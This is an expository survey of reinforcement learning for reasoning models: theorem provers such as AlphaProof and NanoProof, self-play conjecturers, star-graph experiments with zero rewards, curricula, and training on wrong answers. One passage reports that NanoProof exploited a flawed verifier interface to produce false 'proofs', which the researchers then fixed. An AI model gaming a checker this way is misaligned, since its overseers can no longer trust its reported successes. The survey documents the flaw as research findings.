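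Searching longer with an unchanged model would also have produced more proofs, so Polu and colleagues ran a second loop without retraining. They estimated what it would have achieved if all the computation used for training had gone into searching the held-out statements. Expert iteration improved much faster. The estimate is partly an extrapolation, since they fitted a curve to the search-only results and shifted it, but other figures support the same conclusion. The starting model needed 64 attempts per statement to reach 72.0%, while the trained model reached 70.7% with eight.

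### Inequalities of graded difficulty

For a harder test, the researchers wrote a program that generates inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. One setting controls how deeply the program nests them, from 0 to 6, and another controls how complicated the expressions are, from 0 to 7. The researchers used 100 statements for each of the 56 combinations, or 5,600 in total, all without proofs. The prover also received 100 easy inequalities with proofs, all at depth 1, to introduce it to this kind of problem.

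Without retraining, the prover solved none of the 800 statements at depth 6, however many rounds of search it ran. With expert iteration, it solved six (less than 1%), even though nobody had given it a proof at that depth.

A simplified calculation shows how easier statements can have this effect. Suppose the proof of a target statement needs three unfamiliar steps, and an attempt finds each one with probability 1%, independently of the others. Proving the target then takes a million attempts on average. If the training set includes statements that need only the first step, 1% of attempts at these succeed, and training on the successes might raise the probability of finding that step to 50%. Attempts at statements that need the first two steps then succeed 0.5% of the time. Once the probability for the second step has also reached 50%, attempts at the target succeed 0.25% of the time, or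 once in 400.

The last experiment targeted miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formalised competition problems split evenly into validation and test sets. Mathlib contains mostly general theorems and few exercises, so the researchers formalised 327 exercises by hand, 302 of them from two textbooks for school competitions. They again supplied no proofs, and gave the prover eight attempts at each exercise per round.

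| Share of miniF2F test problems solved | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| After expert iteration on mathlib | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| After adding inequalities and exercises | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

The final score of 36.6% was a record in 2022, but it amounts to only about seven more problems than the starting model solved with the same number of attempts. The whole run took about 2,000 days of computing on one A100, a high-end graphics processor of the time. At the reported 0.1 hours per search, that much computing could have run 480,000 searches, or nearly 2,000 for each test problem. The published results stop at 64 attempts, so it is unclear whether the starting model could have reached the same score on miniF2F with that many searches.

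The models proved only 100 of the 327 exercises. Polu and colleagues took this as a sign that the set had too few statements between the easy ones and the hard ones. They also found that the models could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, which kept them from solving most olympiad problems.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trains on far more statements. The company fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean (Google DeepMind, 2024, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*). This produced some 80 million formal statements, according to Chen and Jiang (2026) in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*.

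A wrong translation can still be useful for training. Suppose the original problem is to show that x² is greater than x for every x greater than 1, and the translator drops the condition on x. The new statement fails for x = 0, but Lean can check a disproof as easily as a proof. AlphaProof tries to both prove and disprove the statement, and it learns from whichever attempt succeeds.

The reward favours short proofs. Each tactic subtracts 1 from the score, so a proof with five tactics in a row scores −5. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts. For example, if one part needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the score is −6, including the tactic that split the goal. The reward can therefore distinguish between proofs of the same statement, but a statement that nobody has proved or disproved still gives the policy no successful steps to imitate.

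AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's tree search. A chess program searches, plays a move, and searches again from the new position. A prover never has to commit to a tactic, so AlphaProof runs one search for the whole theorem. It can also sample more tactics at goals it has already visited. When a tactic splits a goal, every part needs a proof, and Chen and Jiang explain that the search starts with the part that looks hardest.

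A value network estimates how many more tactics each goal needs. DeepSeek-AI failed to train a reliable value model for ordinary text. Training one is easier in Lean because every finished proof provides the exact number of remaining tactics at each of its goals as a training target.

When choosing which statements to attempt, AlphaProof favours those it has not yet solved or solves only some of the time, Chen and Jiang write, and it gives more search to those it keeps failing to prove. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) uses a similar rule in an open prover modelled on AlphaProof. After a set number of attempts, the rule gives less weight to statements the prover has solved repeatedly or never solved. Unlike dynamic sampling, this avoids many wasted searches before they happen.

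### Training on variants of a single problem

If the general prover cannot solve a problem, AlphaProof can have a language model write variants of it and train the prover on them together with the original. In a post on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2024) relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: proving the statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. Chen and Jiang also mention generalisations, analogous problems and small changes to the assumptions.

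The prover may be able to prove some of the variants even when it cannot prove the original. If those proofs share steps with a proof of the original, training on them makes the prover more likely to generate those steps. Chen and Jiang report that this training often uncovers approaches that the general prover misses even after days of searching.

DeepMind used the method during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

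The systems and the human contestants worked under different conditions. People translated the problems into Lean by hand for the systems, which took up to three days on a problem. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

Training on variants also takes a lot of compute. Kripner and Straka give AlphaProof's reported compute in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one day's use of one of Google's AI chips. Translating the problems took 100,000 TPU-days and the main reinforcement learning took 80,000. Training on variants took another 500 for each problem. For the 244 test problems of miniF2F, that comes to 122,000 TPU-days, more than the main reinforcement learning run. Each round of variant training is aimed at proving one particular problem, whereas the general prover can attempt any number of new ones.

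### Models that invent statements for each other

The same idea can run throughout training, with a *conjecturer* model inventing statements and a prover model trying to prove them. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) discusses two existing systems of this kind. STP starts from pretrained language models and trains its conjecturer to turn known theorems into slightly harder ones that the current prover can only just prove. Minimo trains a prover from scratch. Both systems use self-play, but the two models cooperate, unlike players of chess or Go.

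Statements that are only just provable are a sensible target because attempts to prove them produce a mixture of successes and failures. However, a conjecture generator can easily meet this target in unhelpful ways. For example, a sum of forty products is harder to evaluate correctly than a single product, but it requires no new idea. Chen and Li report that Minimo's conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated without becoming deeper. STP added filters to remove inelegant conjectures.

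Chen and Li's theory asks when such a pair of models can keep improving. It treats all theorems as points in a graph. Two theorems x and y are neighbours if every prover f in some class of models has nearly the same chance of proving both:

|succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ ε

Here succ(x, f) is the probability that f produces a correct proof of x. If ε is 0.05, the success rate can change by at most five percentage points per link, so a theorem that the current prover always proves must be at least twenty links from one that it never proves. The conjecturer therefore has to reach the harder theorem through intermediate statements.

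In the simplest version, the conjecturer moves from each theorem in the current training distribution to a random neighbour. The prover trains on the new theorems, and the process repeats. Chen and Li prove that if the graph is infinite and well connected, and the prover learns accurately enough from its training data, the number of theorems it can prove with at least a fixed success rate grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

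Well connected means that there is a constant κ for which every finite set A of theorems satisfies

κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

where |∂A| is the number of links leading out of the set and deg(A) counts all the links at each of its theorems. In other words, at least a fixed share of the links must lead somewhere new, however large the set becomes. An endlessly branching tree in which every point has three neighbours meets this condition, because more than a third of the links from any connected set lead outside it. A square grid does not. In a block of 100 by 100 points, only 1% of the links lead out, and the share keeps shrinking as the block grows.

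Chen and Li assume this condition but do not establish it for real mathematics. Their definition of neighbours is also strict, since it must hold for every prover in the class. A model that had memorised only the proof of x would always prove x and never prove a closely related y, so the graph can have many links only if the class excludes such models.

Exponential growth in the number of proved theorems also doesn't guarantee useful progress, because the new theorems could just be ever more complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within τ links of one the prover can already prove. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems. If the first prover's theorems are all in one cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second usually has more new theorems within τ links. Their improved conjecturer chooses among neighbouring theorems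 so that a random walk from its choices spreads out as widely as possible. It estimates which choices overlap using a second model, trained to place related theorems close together.

### Formal provers by late 2026

Large language models have since far outperformed the prover of Polu and colleagues on miniF2F. Kripner and Straka cite test scores of 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 attempts per problem, and 99.6% for Seed-Prover. Goedel-Prover-V2 writes its proofs as text instead of searching tactic by tactic, while Seed-Prover also makes heavy use of feedback from Lean. Success on miniF2F is no longer rare for these systems.

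Harder benchmarks have taken its place, including PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from the Putnam competition for university students. In a January 2026 blog post cited in *h1* (2026), *Logical Intelligence's Aleph solves PutnamBench*, the company claims that its system Aleph now solves the benchmark. This claim needs independent confirmation because the company is reporting on its own product.

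Other recent provers place a general-purpose model inside a program that lets it work with Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) mentions Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code a set of Lean tools, and Delta Prover, which breaks problems into parts and repairs failed proofs. An extension of Kimina-Prover also trains at test time, as AlphaProof does.

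NanoProof applies the earlier approach with far less computation. Kripner and Straka trained a model with about one billion parameters from scratch, first on mathematical text and human Lean proofs, then with 45 hours of reinforcement learning on about 97,000 machine-translated statements. The model solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each. They estimate that AlphaProof used more than 10,000 times as much computation. NanoProof is not yet strong enough for olympiad or Putnam problems, and Kripner and Straka leave open whether small models with search can match large language models given the same amount of computation.

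Many valid steps in these provers' training runs achieve nothing. In one run, the program rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal already on the same path. The prover used 30 tactics to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), and a program that removes unnecessary steps cut the proof to three.

Even a formal verifier can reward false successes. An older version of the interface between NanoProof and Lean did not fully check each step, and the prover found "proofs" of 12 validation problems that Lean rejects. Kripner and Straka corrected the interface and now check every finished proof separately.

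### When no chain of statements leads to the target

All these methods depend on intermediate statements whose proofs contain something required to prove the target. In the calculation with three unfamiliar steps, suppose the training set has statements for practising the first step but none that need only the first two. The prover can raise its success rate on the first step to 50%, but the other two stay at 1%, so the target still takes 20,000 searches on average instead of 400.

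An easier version of the target may also have an entirely different kind of proof. For example, a program can prove Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers up to 1,000 by finding two primes that add up to each number. The same method works up to 10,000 or a million, so it would be easy to generate a long series of gradually harder statements. A prover trained on them would get better at checking cases, but no finite number of cases proves the conjecture for all even numbers.

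In Chen and Li's terms, the target may lie in a part of the graph with few or no links to the theorems the prover already knows. If one link in a thousand leads out of the known part, a conjecturer that moves at random will rarely take it. Their improved conjecturer may take it more often, but it also chooses only among neighbouring theorems, so neither version can reach the target if no link exists.

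A failed run doesn't show whether a chain of useful variants exists. AlphaProof may have failed on the two combinatorics problems because there were no useful variants, because its language model didn't generate them, or because it ran out of time. More computation could help in the last case, but in the first it would only produce more proofs of statements that don't help with the target.

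## A path-finding task on which every sampled answer is wrong

Researchers can generate easier versions of a synthetic task and test whether training on them helps with the original. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a path-finding task on which all of its sampled answers were wrong. They tried standard reinforcement learning and three methods meant to get more out of sparse rewards. All four failed, but standard reinforcement learning worked once they added smaller versions of the task to the training data.

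### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the task in 2024, in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The model receives a list of edges, each joining two numbered nodes. The edges form a star with several branches that meet only at the centre. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch.

In one small example, the edges are 81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81 and 124–199, the start is 97 and the destination is 252. Node 97 connects to 124, 285 and 81. Node 124 leads to 199, 285 leads to 182, and 81 leads to 252, so the answer is 97, 81, 252. The reward is 1 for exactly this path and 0 for any other answer.

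The example has three branches of length three, counting the centre as part of each branch. The hard version has ten branches of length ten, which makes 91 nodes and 90 edges. The only real choice is which branch to take from the centre. A policy that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would be right 10% of the time, and 41% of its groups of five rollouts would contain at least one correct answer. The base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded, so it probably had trouble following branches as well as choosing among them.

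A solver can also avoid the choice at the centre by working backwards from the destination, because each node on the way to the centre has only one new edge to follow. The model could do this in its chain of thought and then reverse the path. But the reward cannot reinforce this method until a rollout succeeds.

Prakash and Buvanesh sampled five rollouts per problem and stopped each experiment after 24 hours or 1,000 iterations, whichever came first. They excluded fine-tuning on worked solutions, though they say in an accompanying blog post (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) that it helped on this task.

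All four methods learned the task on graphs with three branches of length three, where the base model succeeded about 20% of the time before training, but their success rates stayed at zero on the hard graphs.

### Why the four methods failed

The standard method was Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation (A = r − μ). When all five answers fail, each therefore gets an advantage of 0. The only other term in the objective is a small penalty for moving away from the base model, which does not push the policy toward new answers.

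*VinePPO* turns the measurements that Kazemnejad and colleagues made on mathematics problems into a training signal. If V is the share of correct answers among the continuations from a given point (three in this experiment), the advantage of step i is the change in V:

A(i) = V(after step i) − V(before step i)

If one of three continuations sampled before a step succeeds and all three sampled after it succeed, the step's advantage is 2/3. If none succeeds, the advantage is 0. VinePPO therefore depends on correct answers as much as Dr. GRPO does, although it makes better use of them. On the small graphs, it learned in fewer iterations. On the hard graphs, neither using more continuations nor training about five times as long to make up for the slower iterations helped.

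Progress rewards, a method from Setlur and colleagues, estimate the value of each step using a second model. This helper model can succeed where the policy always fails. Each step gets the weight

A + α · [V′(after step i) − V′(before step i)]

where A is the usual group advantage of the whole rollout and V′ is the chance that at least one of four attempts by the helper reaches the right answer. Prakash and Buvanesh set α to 5. When every rollout fails, A is zero and the whole update comes from the helper.

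Setlur and colleagues advise against a helper that is too weak, because it fails after nearly every step, or too strong, because it succeeds even after bad steps. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two helpers. One was trained only on graphs with five branches of length five and solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The other was trained on an equal mixture of these and the hard graphs and solved about 85%. The helpers produced non-zero step advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, but the policy still never solved a hard graph. Its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the context window.

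Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the policy, so a step that helped one did not help the other. Their set-up leaves room for two other explanations, which they do not report testing. One is noise, since they estimated each value from three attempts. If a step changes nothing and a helper succeeds 65% of the time both before and after it, the two estimates will still differ 67% of the time. Non-zero advantages on half the steps are therefore weak evidence of a useful signal.

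The other possible explanation is that the policy repeated characters and never gave an answer because this avoided much of the penalty for a wrong one. The step advantages over a whole rollout add up to the helper's value at the end minus its value at the start. A rollout that ends with a wrong answer has a final value of 0, so its advantages must add up to a negative number.

Best-of-N-aware training, from Chow and colleagues, changes the goal. It maximises the chance that at least one of N answers is right, 1 − p^N, where p is the probability that a single answer is wrong. The hope is that the policy will produce more varied answers, because repeating the same one N times gains nothing. The update samples N answers, takes the best, and gives it one of two weights:

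- if it is correct, N·p^(N−1) / (1 − p^N), which raises its probability
- if it is wrong, N·(1 − p^(N−1)) / (1 − p^N), which lowers its probability

With N = 8, as in the experiment, the formulas give these values:

| Failure rate p | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | How often the best of eight is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 7.6 | 17% |
| 99% | 97 | 7.0 | 92% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 7.0 | 99% |

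Prakash and Buvanesh blame very large negative gradients, which they say arise because the weights grow as p approaches 1. In their printed formulas, however, only the weight for correct answers grows. The weight for wrong answers stays between 7 and 8. It does more damage at high failure rates because it applies to almost every update, with hardly any correct answers to balance it.

Such updates can ruin a policy. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so lowering one raises others, but a wrong answer doesn't show which ones should rise. After many such updates, the policy can stop assigning higher probability to sensible text than to nonsense.

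Prakash and Buvanesh tested best-of-N-aware training on graphs with five branches of length five, which Dr. GRPO can learn. With the usual small penalty for moving away from the base model (a coefficient of 0.001), training made the outputs grow until they consisted of repeated characters. Starting the coefficient at 0.1 and gradually lowering it kept the outputs stable, but the success rate stayed at zero. Capping the weights at 3 did not make the method work on the hard graphs either.

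In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in mathematics. Training a 4-billion-parameter model to maximise pass@k did not make hard problems more solvable, and larger values of k gave worse results.

### Which easier graphs help

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and replaced half of the hard graphs with easier ones. The result depended on which easier graphs they used.

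| Easier half of the training data | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| five branches of length five | learns to solve them |
| two branches of length five | no improvement |
| five branches of length two | no improvement |

In the two unsuccessful mixtures, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Its chains of thought suggest that practice on two-branch graphs led it to stop too early, since it often explored only two of a hard graph's ten branches before committing to an answer. The model learned even less from the graphs of length two. Their paths consist of only the centre and the destination, which are both given in the question, so it learned a simple lookup and showed no sign of backtracking on the larger graphs.

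On a graph with five branches of length five, the model has to follow a branch to its end, go back to the centre if the destination isn't there, and try another. The same procedure solves the hard graphs, which have more and longer branches.

A rough calculation shows how this can produce the first successes. Suppose a policy explores branches one at a time in random order until it finds the destination, and any error in following an edge makes the attempt fail. If it follows each edge correctly half the time, it solves 1.3% of the easier graphs, which have five branches of length five, but only 0.02% of the hard ones. Nearly all early learning therefore comes from the easier graphs. Once practice raises the accuracy per edge to 99%, the policy solves 89% of the easier graphs and 63% of the hard ones, and the hard ones produce many mixed groups. Nobody measured the accuracy per edge in the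 experiment, but the helper trained only on the easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones.

For most tasks, it is hard to tell in advance which easier problems will teach the right procedure, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained on all four kinds of graph in equal proportions. The training reward reached 1.0, and the model learned to solve the hard graphs too. They recommend including every available difficulty instead of searching for the right one. But the mixture included the graphs with five branches of length five, which they already knew to work. The result shows that adding very easy problems to useful ones does little harm, but a broad mixture without useful problems would presumably fail.

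They explain the transfer in terms of skills, meaning sequences of actions that the model learns to produce as a unit. If the model has learned to follow a branch reliably to its end, it searches over ten branches instead of thousands of individual tokens. They offer this as an interpretation, which is consistent with the chains of thought, but they did not measure any such skills.

### Other tests of starting from zero

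These results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters on one synthetic task. Prakash and Buvanesh used the published code for VinePPO but had to write their own versions of other methods. For example, they replaced the trained value network originally used for progress rewards with sampled continuations. All four methods succeeded on the small graphs, so a basic programming error is unlikely. But the policy already had a 20% success rate on those graphs before training, so the comparison provides little evidence about tasks where it succeeds once in a few hundred attempts, which is where better credit assignment might matter most.

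In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) used larger star graphs, with 25 branches of length 20, and a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Before training, the model failed all 16 attempts on each of 50 problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its performance stayed near zero for about 250 steps and then began to improve, without any easier graphs in training.

The model's initial pass rate was probably low but not zero. Eight hundred failures in a row are consistent with a pass rate of up to about 0.4%. Tiwari and colleagues sampled 256 rollouts per step, so even a pass rate of 0.1% would have produced a success in about one step in four. Their instructions also told the model to check which of the centre's neighbours led to the destination. A test in which every attempt fails therefore doesn't prove that training on the same problems can't work.

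Tiwari and colleagues shortened the wait to about 50 steps by having GPT-5.2 read failed attempts and rewrite the instructions between rounds of training. With the early rewrites, the model solved only a few problems, but that was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Unlike using smaller graphs, this method depends on a more capable model.

Theoretical work supports the use of easier problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified one-layer model that starts somewhere on one of two separate chains of n nodes and has to name the end of that chain. If a fixed share of the training examples start near the end, training time grows no faster than n². If every example starts far from the end, the policy stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. This happens because, on long chains,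 whether the final answer is correct gives almost no information about whether any single step was good. Groups in which every answer is wrong are not the cause, since random wandering reaches the right end about half the time.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems at complexity level 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and training on levels 1 to 10 alone gave 91.6%. As with the star graphs, training only on very simple problems failed.

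*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how large the gaps between difficulty levels can be. Its theory measures difficulty by the number of operations the model has to chain together. If each level is only a few times longer than the one before, the model progresses steadily from one to the next. With larger gaps, progress stalls for long periods and then jumps. The step from length five to length ten fits the first pattern, but length cannot be the whole explanation, because the graphs with two branches of length five did not help.

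The main contrary result comes from ordinary mathematics problems. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems it almost never solved, either alone or mixed with 256 easier ones that it solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, performance on the hard problems improved faster at first but levelled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. It was lower still when the easier problems had a success rate of about 60%. They attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems where the model already earns rewards at the expense of those where it doesn't.

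The two findings are compatible if easier problems help only when they share a method with the hard ones. The same search solves every star graph, but a typical easy algebra problem may contain nothing that a hard geometry problem needs. Qu and colleagues tested this with a single hard problem. Adding an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on it. Adding a closely related one did less harm, though training still took longer than on the hard problem alone. But they chose the related problem by the similarity of its text, and problems with similar wording can need different methods. The hard problem in their experiment could also be learned on its own after a lucky first success, so an easier problem could help less than on the star graphs.

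Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sort mathematics problems by how many attempts the model needs, up to 256, and keep enough solvable ones in the training data to avoid too many groups in which every sampled answer is wrong. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they also fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond its limit. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The design doesn't separate the effect of the problem selection from that of the teacher's solutions.

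A policy that starts with zero reward may be able to learn without a teacher or a change to the data. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* tested three alternatives to standard training, but none directly prompts the policy to try a different approach. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a method that does. The policy first writes several different strategies, sampled with more randomness than usual, and then carries each one out with less randomness. The paper reports that this solves tasks the starting model could not, without reference solutions or a stronger model. On a star graph, one such strategy would be to work backwards from the destination, which removes the need to choose a branch.

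## Training on wrong answers

A policy that never solves a problem still produces many wrong answers, which a trainer can use as *negative examples* by lowering their probability. When best-of-N-aware training did this on the star graphs, the outputs degenerated into repeated characters. Yet Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that a model can improve a great deal at mathematics by training only on its mistakes. Whether this can work on problems where every answer is wrong depends on which outputs gain the probability that the wrong answers lose.

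### Two halves of one objective

Zhu and colleagues give each correct rollout a reward of +1 and each incorrect one a reward of −1. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy produces rollout y when given problem x. Maximising the expected reward then combines two aims, each averaged over all the problems:

- *positive sample reinforcement* raises P₊, the sum of π(y|x) over all correct rollouts
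- *negative sample reinforcement* lowers P₋, the sum of π(y|x) over all incorrect rollouts

Separate models were trained on only the correct rollouts (positive-only training) or only the incorrect ones (negative-only training). Both versions had to omit the usual normalisation, which would have turned all the rewards into zeros.

Every rollout is either correct or incorrect, so P₊ and P₋ add up to 1, and lowering one raises the other by the same amount. With unlimited samples and very small steps, the two halves would produce identical updates. They differ in practice because training uses only a few rollouts per problem, and the update depends on which ones the policy samples.

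### What one update does to the next token

A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. It turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose the policy sampled a token with probability π_y, and let π_v be the probability of some other token. The update changes the logits in proportion to these amounts:

| | Sampled token | Every other token |
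|---|---|---|
| Correct rollout | +π_y(1 − π_y) | −π_y π_v |
| Incorrect rollout | −π_y(1 − π_y) | +π_y π_v |

Suppose there are three possible next tokens. Token A has probability 0.6 and leads to a wrong answer, token B has 0.3 and leads to the right one, and token C has 0.1. The trainer can either penalise A or reward B. The probabilities in the table assume a step size of 1, so the logits change by the amounts shown.

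| Token | Before | Logit change if A is penalised | After | Logit change if B is rewarded | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.24 | 50.4% | −0.18 | 51.8% |
| B | 30% | +0.18 | 38.3% | +0.21 | 38.2% |
| C | 10% | +0.06 | 11.3% | −0.03 | 10.0% |

Token B gains almost the same amount either way, and the main difference is the effect on C. Penalising A raises the logits of B and C in proportion to their original probabilities, three to one. Rewarding B lowers the logit of every other token, including C, which might have started another correct solution. If the trainer keeps rewarding B, C's probability will eventually fall close to zero.

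If C also leads to a wrong answer, the policy receives a penalty whenever it samples C. On average, that penalty contributes +0.06 for A, +0.03 for B and −0.09 for C. The two penalties together then average −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03, which is the same as the average effect of rewarding B.

An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading probability more evenly, is a common alternative for keeping it varied. In the example, the bonus would change the logits in proportion to −0.23, +0.09 and +0.14, raising the unlikely token C more than B. Zhu and colleagues point out that it can promote tokens that make no sense, simply because they are rare.

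They also describe two safeguards in negative-only training. First, if the sampled token had a probability of 0.99, the factor π_y(1 − π_y) is about 0.01, so training hardly affects ordinary words and grammar in a wrong answer. Second, the penalties for a mistake stop once the model stops making it. But the second safeguard never applies on a problem that the policy never solves, because every new rollout brings another penalty.

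### Results on mathematics

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with 1,024 problems per batch and eight rollouts per problem. They sampled 256 answers per test problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 from Qwen3-4B. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
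|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With one attempt per problem, negative-only training comes within a point of GRPO on both tests, although it never reinforces a correct answer. With 256 attempts on MATH, negative-only training matches the base model, while positive-only training falls almost six points below it. Positive-only training already trails the base model on MATH at four attempts, scoring 81.6% compared with 83.7%.

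The entropy measurements fit the token-level analysis. Negative-only training kept entropy close to the base model's throughout. Positive-only training reduced it quickly, and GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization fell in between.

*Weighted-REINFORCE* trains on both correct and incorrect rollouts but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. On MATH, it scored best or tied for best at every number of attempts up to 64. Zhu and colleagues recommend it over training only on incorrect rollouts, partly because models trained that way got noticeably worse after hundreds of update steps.

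The AIME results at 256 attempts are weaker evidence. The test has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, trained the same base model on the same dataset, also with a weight of 0.1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. They got the reverse order at 256 attempts, with 50.0% for this weighting and 53.3% for plain GRPO. They also show a run with fixed weights that collapsed, as wrong answers multiplied and fully solved problems disappeared. Training became less stable as the penalty grew relative to the reward.

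Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length, and a weaker non-thinking mode, which the researchers trained. Negative-only training brought the non-thinking mode to 94.0% on MATH with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, close to the untrained model's 94.5% and 97.8% in thinking mode. GRPO did about equally well (93.9% and 98.2%), but positive-only training made the MATH results worse. In this case, the model already had the ability, and the penalties removed the behaviors that kept it from showing.

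Neither model failed on every attempt. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.4% of the MATH test problems at least once in eight attempts. If the training problems were about as hard, roughly one group in nine would have been all wrong at the start. Zhu and colleagues did not test removing these groups, so their results don't show whether the groups helped.

### Do trained models solve more problems than their base models?

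The results for many attempts bear on a dispute about whether RLVR adds new reasoning ability. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with RLVR beat their base models with one attempt but often do worse with hundreds. They concluded that the training only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues claim that long training runs do add new reasoning ability.

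Zhu and colleagues' results for positive-only training support Yue and colleagues. Their results for GRPO are mixed, since it falls behind the base model on MATH but not on AIME. Negative-only training does not fall behind, but at 256 attempts on MATH it does no better than the base model. Zhu and colleagues say that penalties refine what the model knows and do not introduce entirely new behaviour.

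The most favourable evidence for an expansion comes from Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with NOPO, which penalises programs that fail a few public tests but doesn't reward those that pass. The final evaluation used complete test suites.

| Share of problems solved (%) | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 512 attempts |
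|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

GRPO had the best result with one attempt and the worst with 512, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues described. NOPO hardly improved the result with one attempt but solved many more problems with 512 attempts. Of the 239 CodeContests problems, NOPO solved 40 that the base model never solved in 512 attempts and failed on only two that the base model solved.

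However, the policy had trained on the same problems used in this comparison. It had seen only the public tests, but 150 steps with 16 problems each gave it about 160 practice attempts per CodeContests problem. The 40 additional problems show that training made solutions easier to find on practised problems, which matters here, but they are weak evidence about new ones. On unseen problems, the available results cover at most 16 attempts. The model trained on CodeContests solved 32.1% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming benchmark, compared with 22.9% for the base model and 24.6% for GRPO.

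As with the star graphs, a long run of failures doesn't prove that a solution is out of reach. Large-k scores in mathematics may also include lucky guesses, since an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and one of 256 attempts may match it by chance. Programs are much less likely to pass a complete test suite by luck.

Whether RLVR narrows or widens the range of problems a model can solve with many attempts therefore depends on the training method. Standard GRPO often narrows that range, while other methods can preserve or widen it. Cai and colleagues' curriculum also widened it, though with help from a teacher's solutions.

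### When the right token is very unlikely

In the example with three tokens, penalising the mistake worked well because the right token already had a probability of 0.3. Suppose instead that two wrong tokens, A and B, have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.399, and the right token, C, has 0.001. Penalising A changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.24, +0.2394 and +0.0006. With a step size of 1, A falls from 60% to 48.2%, B rises from 39.9% to 51.7%, and C rises from 0.100% to 0.102%. More than 99.9% of the probability taken from A goes to B. When the policy next samples B, most of the probability that the penalty takes from B goes back to A.

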